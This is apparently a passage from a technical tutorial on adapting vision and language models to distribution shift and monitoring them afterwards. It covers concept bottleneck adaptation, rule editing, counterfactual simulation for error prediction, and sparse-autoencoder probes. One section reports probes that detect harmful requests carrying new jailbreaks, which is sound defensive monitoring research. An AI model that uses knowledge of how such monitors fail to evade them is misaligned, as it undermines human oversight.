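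Other results are less favourable. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) divided an image classifier into seven groups of layers and tried correcting every possible set of three, 35 in all. The set chosen using the diagnosis ranked 11th, no better than a random pick. No set changed accuracy by more than roughly 0.2 percentage points, so there was little to gain from any choice. Still, few studies test the alternatives this thoroughly. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) adapted networks that approximate physical simulations. Tuning only the output layer and the layers that rescale activations was no better than training a new network from scratch, and tuning the whole network gave the lowest error.

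### Adapting without labels

Lee and colleagues also tested MEMO, a method that adapts a model as unlabelled images arrive. It makes several altered copies of each image and adjusts the model to make its average prediction across them more confident. The researchers either reset the model after every image or let the changes accumulate.

| Layers adapted | CIFAR-10-C, reset | CIFAR-10-C, accumulated | ImageNet-C, reset | ImageNet-C, accumulated |
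|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| All | 71.7% | 69.7% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| Early blocks (two for CIFAR, one for ImageNet) | 69.0% | 75.3% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Last layer | 67.9% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

When changes accumulated from image to image in all layers, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell to 1.8%. The model may have become more confident by giving the same few answers to every image. Freezing the later layers prevented this collapse. When the model was reset after every image, tuning all layers worked better than freezing the later ones.

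*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) still lists unreliable self-supervision as a weakness of methods that adapt an ordinary model without labels. These methods also depend on assumptions about the shift. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025), for example, assumes that features causally connected to the answer keep the same relation to it, and that only the other features change. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey limited to covariate shift, gives an example of concept shift, which such methods leave out. Features of a road surface that meant "safe" in dry weather may mean "unsafe" in wet weather. A model that becomes more confident in its old answers will then only make the error worse.

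### Rewriting one rule

Sometimes the engineer knows what the model should treat differently. In *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) wanted a standard ImageNet classifier to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. In one photograph of a police van, they marked the road and replaced it with a snow texture. They then changed the weights of one layer so that it would respond to the snowy road as it had to the ordinary one.

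The method treats the layer as a memory that turns *keys* (what enters the layer at one place in the image) into *values* (what leaves it). Let *k\** be the key for snowy road and *v\** the value for ordinary road. For a linear layer with weights *W* and a single pair, the smallest suitable change is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

Multiplying *W′* by *k\** gives *v\**, as intended. The matrix *C* records which keys are common in ordinary images, and its inverse reduces the effect of the change on them. In the simplest case, where *C* is the identity matrix and all keys have length one, a key at right angles to *k\** keeps its old value, and one with a cosine similarity of 0.5 receives half the change. Real layers are not linear and a road covers many places in the image, so the researchers use optimisation to find an update of the same form.

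On real photographs of vehicles in snow, the edit improved accuracy across several classes, including classes not used in the edit, such as fire trucks and school buses. Fine-tuning on the same police van image, in one layer or several, brought no improvement. Fine-tuning uses the label, so it trains the network only to answer "police van" for similar images, whereas the edit changes only how the layer represents snow on a road, without using the label.

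Larger tests with artificially altered images support this explanation. The researchers made changes such as giving wheels a wooden texture, then used a few examples from one class to correct the resulting errors. Editing and fine-tuning both worked on that class. With only three examples, editing also reduced errors in other classes, often by more than 20 percentage points, while fine-tuning usually caused more errors there than it fixed. CLIP can also mislabel an object as an iPod when the picture includes a paper note reading "iPod". When the researchers tried to correct this error, fine-tuning could make the model associate the note with the class of the training picture instead.

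On 246 ordinary test images that contained snow, the edit lowered the classifier's accuracy only slightly, from 92.3% to 91.1%, a difference of three images. Santurkar and colleagues warn that the edit would be inappropriate if the model needed snow to recognise some of its classes. They also used slightly more data than "one example" suggests, because they chose the settings using the larger set of altered images. The test with real paper notes had only six photographs.

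Shah and colleagues also stopped written labels from misleading CLIP, but they did it by ablating components rather than rewriting weights. The snow edit uses the same kind of weight update as ROME, which worked at almost every layer that Hase and colleagues tried, so the snow edit's success doesn't show that the error came from the chosen layer.

### Updating a concept bottleneck

Concept bottleneck models offer three places to make a change: the concept scores, the final layer that weighs them, and the list of concepts. CONDA, a method that Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) propose in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, updates all three using only unlabelled target images and some stored statistics from the source. If φ(*x*) is the vector that a foundation model produces for an image, the adapted model computes

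$$f(x) = \underbrace{WC\,\phi(x) + b}_{\text{original concepts}} + \underbrace{\tilde W\tilde C\,\phi(x) + \tilde b}_{\text{added concepts}}$$

where each row of *C* is a concept's direction and *W* holds the final layer's weights. CONDA first adjusts *C* so that the scores for each class resemble those in the source. Next it adjusts *W* and *b*, and finally it learns a few new concepts with their own weights.

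These steps need class labels, so CONDA generates its own using two predictors built on the same foundation model. One is a zero-shot predictor that compares images with class names, and the other is a linear probe trained on the source data. CONDA uses the more confident prediction as the label. The table shows average accuracy on the target data before and after adaptation, for a model with a ready-made list of concepts and one that learned its concepts from data.

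| Target data | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Ready-made concepts | Learned concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 66.7% | 84.1% | 82.6% → 84.4% | 89.8% → 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 51.9% | 55.3% | 51.5% → 53.9% | 72.3% → 70.8% |
| Waterbirds | 61.1% | 54.1% | 32.0% → 60.7% | 45.0% → 61.1% |
| MetaShift | 94.7% | 80.4% | 84.5% → 93.7% | 90.5% → 93.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 84.6% | 93.7% | 89.7% → 91.2% | 95.0% → 92.5% |

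In nine of the ten cases, the adapted model was within 2.5 points of the better of the two predictors. CONDA therefore seems mostly to teach the concept model to imitate its labellers, which helps when they are better than the model and hurts when they are worse. An engineer who needs only accuracy could use the better predictor directly, but adapting the concept model keeps an explanation that people can read.

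Different steps helped with different shifts. For corrupted images, adjusting the concept scores alone worked better than all three steps together. For changed backgrounds, adjusting the final layer alone worked about as well as all three or better. Choi and colleagues note that this matches the surgical fine-tuning results, with the concept scores corresponding to the early layers.

The adapted Waterbirds model shows how adaptation differs from repair. Before adaptation its accuracy was 32%, well below chance, so the backgrounds in the target data must usually have suggested the wrong bird. After adaptation, land concepts counted in favour of "waterbird". The model now relied on the opposite shortcut, which suits this target but would fail on the original data. CONDA also added five concepts, three of which matched feathers, wings and beaks. The original list lacked these features, and they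 could help in either setting.

### Successors to CONDA

*Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents CUDA, a method that trains on labelled source images and unlabelled target images together, without self-made labels. One part of the network learns to predict from the concept representations which setting an image came from, and the rest learns to make that prediction difficult. CUDA stops reducing the difference between the two settings once it is small enough, because making them look identical would be a mistake if a concept really is more common in one of them. The table compares accuracy on four targets.

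| Method | Waterbirds, 2 classes | Waterbirds, 200 species | Digits on photographic backgrounds | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 59.3% | 1.9% | 11.6% | 69.8% |
| Concept model, not adapted | 53.1% | 29.0% | 29.7% | 72.1% |
| CONDA | 70.2% | 0.8% | 9.8% | 13.1% |
| GH++ (no concepts) | 45.7% | 79.9% | 59.4% | 76.0% |
| CUDA | 92.9% | 75.9% | 95.2% | 78.9% |

CONDA severely reduced the model's accuracy on species and digits, where the zero-shot labels were nearly useless. Poor zero-shot labels do not explain its failure on skin, which may have another cause, or the researchers may not have found good settings for a competitor's method. CUDA also has the advantage of using source images labeled for every concept, which it requires and many engineers do not have.

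A few labelled target images allow a much simpler approach. He, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, compare each concept's scores on four or eight images per class with its stored scores from the source. They then adjust only the concept scores. If a concept is erratic for more than half of the classes, they set its score to zero. If it is erratic for fewer classes and normally indicates one of them, they double its score.

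Adjusting the concepts with four images per class raised one skin classifier's accuracy on new data from 65.7% to 70.3% and lowered its accuracy on the old data only from 75.3% to 74.5%. Fine-tuning with eight images per class raised accuracy on the new data to 69.7% but lowered it on the old data to 61.4%. The trade-off was much sharper for white blood cells. One model's accuracy on images from a new laboratory rose from 37.4% to 55.0% with adjusted concepts and to 75.7% with fine-tuning, but fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on the old images from 99.8% to 63.0%. Fine-tuning is clearly better here if each laboratory can run its own copy of the model, but it is unacceptable if one copy must serve both.

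The concept list may also become outdated. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (Du, Dou and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to produce the final layer's weights from descriptions of the concepts, so an engineer can replace the whole list without retraining the model.

| Method | Concept scores | Final layer | Concept list | Data from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONDA | Realigned | Adjusted | Extended | Unlabelled images |
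| CUDA | Retrained | Retrained | Unchanged | Unlabelled images |
| He and colleagues | Some set to zero or doubled | Unchanged | Unchanged | Four to eight labelled images per class |
| Du and colleagues | Computed for the new concepts | Weights generated from the new concepts | Replaced | None required to swap the list |

### From diagnosis to action

Before adapting the model, the engineer should save a copy and set aside a sample of source data. After adapting it, the engineer should compare the two versions' answers on each example in that sample. Worse performance on the source data matters if the adapted model will still be used in the old environment or if the old conditions may return. The diagnosis only suggests where to start, so the engineer should choose between the suggested change and plain fine-tuning by testing both on held-out target examples.

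| Diagnosis | Action | Data needed | Check for harm on the old distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken data pipeline | Fix the pipeline and leave the model alone | Logs that reveal the fault | Rerun old records and confirm that predictions have not changed |
| More of the hard but familiar inputs | Reweight the source data and retrain | Labelled source data, unlabelled target inputs | Accuracy on the inputs that lost weight |
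| Inputs that the source lacks | Collect examples and retrain | Labelled examples of the new kind | Accuracy in each old group |
| Noise, lighting or staining | Tune the first block, or realign concept scores | A few labelled images per class, or unlabelled images and stored source statistics | Accuracy on clean source images |
| New subtypes of known classes | Tune a middle block | A small labelled target set | Accuracy on each old subtype |
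| Changed relation between features and answers | Tune the last layer | Labelled target examples | Expect a loss, and keep the old model for the old setting |
| Spurious feature that the model should never use | Delete it, or retrain the last layer on balanced groups (Deep Feature Reweighting) | Examples with and without the feature; for retraining, labelled examples from every group | Accuracy in groups that the shortcut used to help |
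| Unfamiliar version of a known concept, such as a snowy road | Rewrite the rule | One edited image, plus others for choosing settings | Accuracy on old images that contain the new feature, such as skis on snow |
| Concept missing from a bottleneck | Add or replace concepts | Descriptions of the concepts, or target images with reliable labels | Source accuracy, and whether the new weights make sense |
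| Several changes at once | Distribute adapters by diagnostic score, or tune all layers | Labelled target examples | Accuracy on old tasks, including unrelated ones |

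## Predicting errors after deployment

Most of the inputs a repaired or adapted model receives after deployment are unlabeled, but engineers still want to know which of its answers are probably wrong. They usually look at the model's *confidence*, the probability it assigned to its answer. They can also train a probe on past activations to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Both methods depend on patterns in familiar data that may not hold after a distribution shift.

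*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's intermediate results can be used to predict its errors. If a model gets familiar inputs right by computing a particular intermediate result, an engineer can check whether it also computes that result on a new input. If it doesn't, its answer is less trustworthy.

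### Counterfactual simulation

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a simple description of how the model solves the task. The simplest such description is a chain from the input *X* through an intermediate variable *V* to the answer *Y*. When the question is which country a city is in, *V* is the country the model has retrieved.

The next step is to find *V* in the activations. Huang and colleagues use a search procedure that looks for a set of perpendicular directions, the rows of a matrix *Q*, that together carry the variable. If *h*<sub>new</sub> is the activation on a new input and *h*<sub>fam</sub> is the activation at the corresponding place on a familiar one, they can transplant the new value of *V* into the familiar run by replacing *h*<sub>fam</sub> with

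$$h' = (I - Q^\top Q)\,h_{\text{fam}} + Q^\top Q\,h_{\text{new}}$$

The first term keeps everything in the familiar activation except its value of *V*, and the second adds the value from the new input. This is activation patching applied to part of an activation. The search uses pairs of familiar inputs that the model answers correctly, and adjusts *Q* until transplanting the value of *V* changes the answers as the description predicts.

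To judge a new input, the engineer transplants its value of *V* into *k* familiar inputs and counts how often the result is the expected one:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i = y_i^*\big]$$

Here *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is the model's answer after the transplant and *y<sub>i</sub>*\* is the answer that should follow if the usual mechanism was at work. In a simple chain, *y<sub>i</sub>*\* is just the model's own answer to the new input, so no label is necessary. For example, if the model places Cusco in Peru, then transplanting *V* into questions about Paris and Osaka should make it answer "Peru" to those as well. Using many familiar inputs averages out the influence of everything else in them, which Huang and colleagues call the background *B*:

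$$P(Y\mid V) = E_B\big[P(Y\mid V,B)\big]$$

### Dollars and lira

In one task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Earlier research had described a mechanism that checks separately whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and gives the answer "yes" only if both are true. The model was right 96% of the time when prices had a dollar sign but only 91% of the time when they had a lira sign, although the comparison of the numbers is the same.

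Suppose the model answers yes to a new question, "Does an item at ₺7.50 cost between ₺5 and ₺10?" Both checks should then have come out true. The engineer can test this on familiar dollar questions.

| Familiar question | Normal answer | Transplanted from the lira question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a $2 item cost between $5 and $10? | No, fails the lower check | Lower check | Yes |
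| Does a $12 item cost between $5 and $10? | No, fails the upper check | Upper check | Yes |

If nine out of ten such transplants produce a "yes", the model probably handled the lira question in the usual way. If only four do, it may have reached its answer another way, and a person should review the answer. A "no" is harder to verify because, as Huang and colleagues observed, the model may skip the upper check when the lower one fails.

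On the lira questions, counterfactual simulation distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.856. Confidence scored 0.631, and an ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.627, although the probe had reached 0.955 with dollar signs. The method needed to compare final answers, since a version that compared the probabilities of the first words of the reply scored 0.624.

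### Results on five tasks

The other four tasks were to pick out the name that appears only once in a sentence, say which country a city is in, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and pretend, as instructed, not to know the Harry Potter books. In the last task, the model errs if it reveals which book a passage comes from. The table gives the AUC for familiar inputs and for seven of the ten shifts.

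| Task | Inputs | Confidence | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | Familiar | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| | Lira sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Unrepeated name | Familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| City's country | Familiar | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.908 |
| | Prompt in Japanese | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| | Example cities all from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
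| Exam questions | Familiar | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| | Misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter | Familiar | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| | Longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| | Reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

On familiar inputs the ordinary probe was better than counterfactual simulation on three tasks out of five, so there is little reason to use the more complicated method there. Its advantage appears after a shift. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts and raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. (The confidence column shows the best of four versions for each row, which is generous. Even so, counterfactual simulation is ahead by about 10 points on average over the seven shifts.)

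Larger shifts also affected counterfactual simulation less than confidence. In the country task, the prompt includes two example cities. When both were in Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89% and one version of confidence had an AUC of 0.903. When both were in Suriname, accuracy was 72% and the AUC for that version of confidence fell to 0.693. Counterfactual simulation had an AUC of 0.93 in both cases.

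A detector with an AUC of 0.856 still raises many false alarms when errors are uncommon. It might flag 70% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. The model would get about 90 of 1,000 lira questions wrong. The detector would flag 63 of those errors along with 137 correct answers, so about two thirds of the flagged answers would be correct, and it would miss the other 27 errors.

Running the model on *k* familiar inputs for every new one is expensive. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested *value probing*, which trains a small classifier to read the value of *V* from the directions in *Q*. Its score for a new input is the probability of the likeliest value:

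$$\text{score} = \max_j\, p_j(V)$$

The score will usually be low if the activation lies between two values or far from all of them. Value probing takes only one run of the model, and its AUC on the lira questions was 0.777, well above the AUC for confidence. But it was generally less accurate than the full method, and its AUC on Chinese names was only 0.611.

How well a probe predicts errors also depends on where it reads from. On Chinese names, a correctness probe trained on the directions that carry *V* scored 0.806, compared with 0.607 for the same kind of probe at the last token. An engineer who has located a mechanism but finds transplants impractical can at least put the probe there.

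### The mechanism has to be known already

Both methods require someone to have already worked out how the model solves the task. This was possible for the price and name tasks because they are so simple that a few lines of code could compute the right answer, which would be a better check than either method. The exam questions are more realistic, but the researchers knew only how the model selects an option, not how it works through the law or algebra, and the improvement over confidence was small. Counterfactual simulation would have taken too much computation on a 70-billion-parameter model, so they didn't run it.

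The method also assumes that the right answer depends on the input in the same way as before. If a border moved and a city changed countries, the model could retrieve the old country by its usual mechanism, and the transplants would all work. Counterfactual simulation can therefore help under covariate shift, but under concept shift it would wrongly predict that outdated answers are correct. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that an ablation or a patch supports a claim about the conditions tested, and that researchers should state the further assumptions needed to extend the claim to new conditions.

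### Will a correct answer survive a change?

An engineer choosing between models may also want to know whether a model that solved a problem would still solve it if the details changed. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of generalisation in attention patterns. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) is a competition on this question, using problems from mathematical olympiads and models that did well in an earlier contest, the AI Mathematical Olympiad.

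Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change, such as new numbers. They must predict whether the model will fail on most of the changed versions. To create those versions, mathematicians rewrite each solution as a short program that gives the right answer for any suitable inputs. For instance, one geometry problem gives the three sides of a triangle, and the program recomputes the answer when the sides change. The organisers planned 150 training problems and 30 secret test problems. With at least eight models, the test problems produce about 240 test cases, and entries are judged mainly by the share they classify correctly.

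The organisers tried two simple baselines on one model with 8 billion parameters. A probe on the last token of the input was right in 58% of cases, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right in 69%. Guessing would give 50%. The margins of error were 7.5 and 10 points, so it isn't clear that the classifier is better. Neither baseline comes close to reliably predicting whether a solution is robust, and nobody has a description of olympiad reasoning as precise as the two checks in the price task.

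### Probes and autoencoders on new data

Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained on data, so they can also fail when the data changes. Many researchers expected probes that use only a few meaningful SAE features to generalize better than ordinary probes, because a probe that uses every number in an activation can pick up minor spurious correlations.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea on detecting harmful requests to a chat model, Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's restrictions. Some of the harmless prompts contained harmful-looking text but asked only for something like a word count. The team trained probes on about 4,000 prompts with four jailbreaks, then tested them on prompts from other collections with two new jailbreaks.

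A plain linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, and it did well on held-out prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The SAEs also seem to lose some of the relevant information. Training a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals lowered the AUC by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones.

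The SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and the team then noticed that the harmless prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the comparison, so the linear probe's excellent score is partly due to the SAEs.

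*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on a much wider range of tasks, though two researchers worked on both studies, so the studies are not fully independent. On 113 text classification datasets, adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods brought no overall improvement. The researchers also tested on shifted inputs, such as translated text, for eight of the datasets, and ordinary logistic regression generally did better than the SAE probe.

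In one experiment, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the sentences, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. Nothing in its description, "mentions of living rooms", indicated this. A repair such as SHIFT, which deletes features that a person has judged irrelevant, could fail in the same way if the deleted features respond only to English.

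The researchers also checked whether spurious features caused the drop in AUC on shifted data. They had a language model rank the features by relevance and removed the least relevant ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 in two of three tasks, much less than the shift had lowered it. Most of the drop apparently came from relevant features that were no longer predictive.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found flaws in datasets, but showed that SAEs were not essential for this. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, one of the best SAE features responded to full stops, and the AI texts ended with a full stop more often than the human texts. When they ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it too responded most strongly to punctuation. Labelled features may be convenient for an engineer who already has a suitable SAE, but looking at the text that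 most activates a linear probe can reveal the same problem.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that linear probes, too, can fail when familiar concepts occur in new combinations. A model may represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions. This is possible because few concepts are present at a time, but the directions representing the concepts overlap, so one concept can mask another.

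Take an invented model that represents three concepts in two dimensions, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). If *z*<sub>1</sub>, *z*<sub>2</sub> and *z*<sub>3</sub> are the amounts of each concept, the activation is

$$h = (z_1 - z_3,\; z_2 - z_3)$$

In the training data, the first concept occurs only with the second, and the second also occurs with the third. A probe that reports the first concept whenever the first number in the activation exceeds 0.5 therefore detects every amount above 0.5, since *z*<sub>3</sub> is zero whenever *z*<sub>1</sub> is not. If a new input has *z*<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 and *z*<sub>3</sub> = 0.8, its activation is (0.1, −0.8), and the probe misses the first concept because 0.1 is below the threshold.

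The information is still there. If amounts can't be negative and at most two concepts are present, only 0.9 of the first and 0.8 of the third produce (0.1, −0.8). Sparse coding finds such solutions by searching separately for each input:

$$\min_z\; \tfrac12\lVert h - Dz\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The columns of *D* are the concepts' directions, and the second term favours solutions with few concepts. An SAE's encoder skips this search and estimates the amounts in a single step learned from the training data, so it may also have learned which concepts usually occur together.

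Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data with up to 10,000 concepts. Sparse coding with the true directions was about 97% accurate on new combinations of concepts, so the problem is solvable. The SAEs did poorly, and replacing their encoders with a separate search for each input hardly helped, because the SAEs had learned the wrong directions. An older method, which alternates between searching for the amount of each direction in an input and updating the directions, reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. This worked with up to about 500 concepts. With many more, the older method also failed to find the right directions and was less accurate than the probe.

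The argument explains how a probe with a perfect test score can fail, but the evidence for it comes from artificial data. On eight real text datasets, the older method averaged 95.8%, a linear probe 95.6% and an SAE 94.6%, but none of those datasets tests combinations absent from the training data. Google DeepMind's linear probe performed almost perfectly on new jailbreaks, so engineers shouldn't abandon linear probes because of this argument, but they should test them on such combinations.

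Another proposed remedy is to update an existing SAE for the new setting. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a distribution shift changes which directions a model mainly uses, so the SAE's directions no longer match them. The proposed method rotates the SAE's directions towards those most active in the new data, then refits them to reconstruct the new activations. It needs only about 2,000 unlabelled activations and takes 0.5 to 30 seconds, depending on the model.

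To evaluate the update, they removed the 32 features that seemed most important for a prediction and measured how much the model's score for that prediction fell, relative to its original value. A larger drop means the SAE found features that matter more. The update raised this measure from 0.667 to 0.809 for GPT-2, a small, old language model, on financial filings. Retraining the SAE on 100 million tokens gave a slightly lower 0.797. The measure rose only from 0.789 to 0.794 for Llama-3.1-8B on prompts designed to induce false answers.

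The update does not change the encoder, so each feature responds to the same inputs as before. For example, the update could not make the "living room" feature respond to French. It does change the features' directions, so an engineer who plans to ablate a feature after the update should check its effect again.

### A lower probe score may reflect the data

Suppose an engineer tracks how well a probe can read some quantity from a model's activations, and the score falls at a new site. The model may represent the quantity less well there, or the new inputs may simply contain less information about it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to tell these apart. The *floor* is how well one can predict the quantity from a few simple inputs without the model, and the *ceiling* is how well one can predict it from the full input. Garg measures the share of the gap between them that the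 probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

*R*² is the share of the variation that a prediction explains.

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies correctly, a model has to infer how much the true effect differs between them, which the input doesn't include. A probe predicted the logarithm of the total weight. Garg then shifted the data so that random error within each study mostly hid the differences between studies.

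| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of the gap recovered | 78% | 82% |

The probe's score fell by more than a third, but even an ideal predictor could now explain only 47% of the variation. The models still represented about four fifths of what could be learned from the data beyond the simple inputs. Their representation was as good as before, but an engineer who looked only at the first row might have retrained a model to fix it.

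The models' prediction error still rose 12 to 15 times after the shift. Before the shift, it was within 3% of the error of an ideal estimator that knew the hidden differences, and afterwards it was 2.1 to 2.6 times that estimator's error. A stable probe therefore can't replace checking the models' answers.

Outside artificial tasks, the ceiling is usually unknown, and underestimating it makes the model look better than it is. The floor is much easier to estimate and often informative. Garg re-examined published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and social class from a chat model's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier that saw only short word sequences from the conversations reached 92% to 98%, so those probes are weak evidence that the model represents its users. By contrast, a text classifier that Garg trained on true and false statements about numbers did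 no better than guessing on statements about translations, while the published probes reached 97%.

### A monitoring procedure

Before deployment, the engineer should start with three signals that are easy to compute: the model's confidence on held-out source data, a linear probe trained to predict errors, and a simple classifier trained to predict them from the raw input alone. Comparing the three on deliberately shifted inputs, such as new wording or another language, will show which is worth running. Counterfactual simulation is worth adding only if someone already knows the mechanism and the simulation beats these baselines.

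For image classifiers, SAE features can also help detect unfamiliar inputs without labels. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare an image's features at several layers with the average for the class the model predicted. On images of things outside the known classes, this method had an average AUC of 0.924 with a transformer, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. With an older type of network, it was only slightly ahead, at 0.896 to 0.893. The model doesn't necessarily get unfamiliar images wrong, so a rise in these differences is a reason to label some data rather than to change the model.

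**The engineer needs labels for a random sample from the new setting.** The sample should include answers that no detector flagged, because otherwise the engineer will never find the errors that the detectors miss. Labels are also the only reliable way to notice concept shift. Suppose the model had a 5% error rate when the engineer accepted it, and people now label 400 random answers a month. They should find about 20 errors if the rate hasn't changed. If the engineer sets a warning at 32 errors, fewer than 1% of months will produce a false alarm. A true error rate of 10% would trigger the warning about nine times out of ten, but a rate of 7% would trigger it only about a quarter of the time, so pooling several months helps to detect smaller increases.

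The same sample gives a rough check of whether the error detector still works. With 20 errors among 400 answers, an AUC of 0.85 has a margin of error of about 0.11. If the detector has clearly got worse but the model's error rate is steady, the engineer should replace the detector and leave the model alone.

**A diagnosis needs repeating when it no longer explains the errors.** After a warning, the engineer should first rule out a broken data pipeline and a change in how people label, then take the test that supported the original diagnosis and rerun it on the new errors. If painting over a marker used to correct half of an X-ray model's false alarms and still does, the cause is probably the same and the existing repair needs extending. If it now corrects hardly any, the engineer should start again by measuring what changed and looking for new slices. The engineer should also rerun the test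 immediately after any update to the model, the prompt format or the data pipeline, even if the error rate looks normal. For the web agent, steering along the probe's direction corrected far fewer errors when the same actions were presented as a numbered list.
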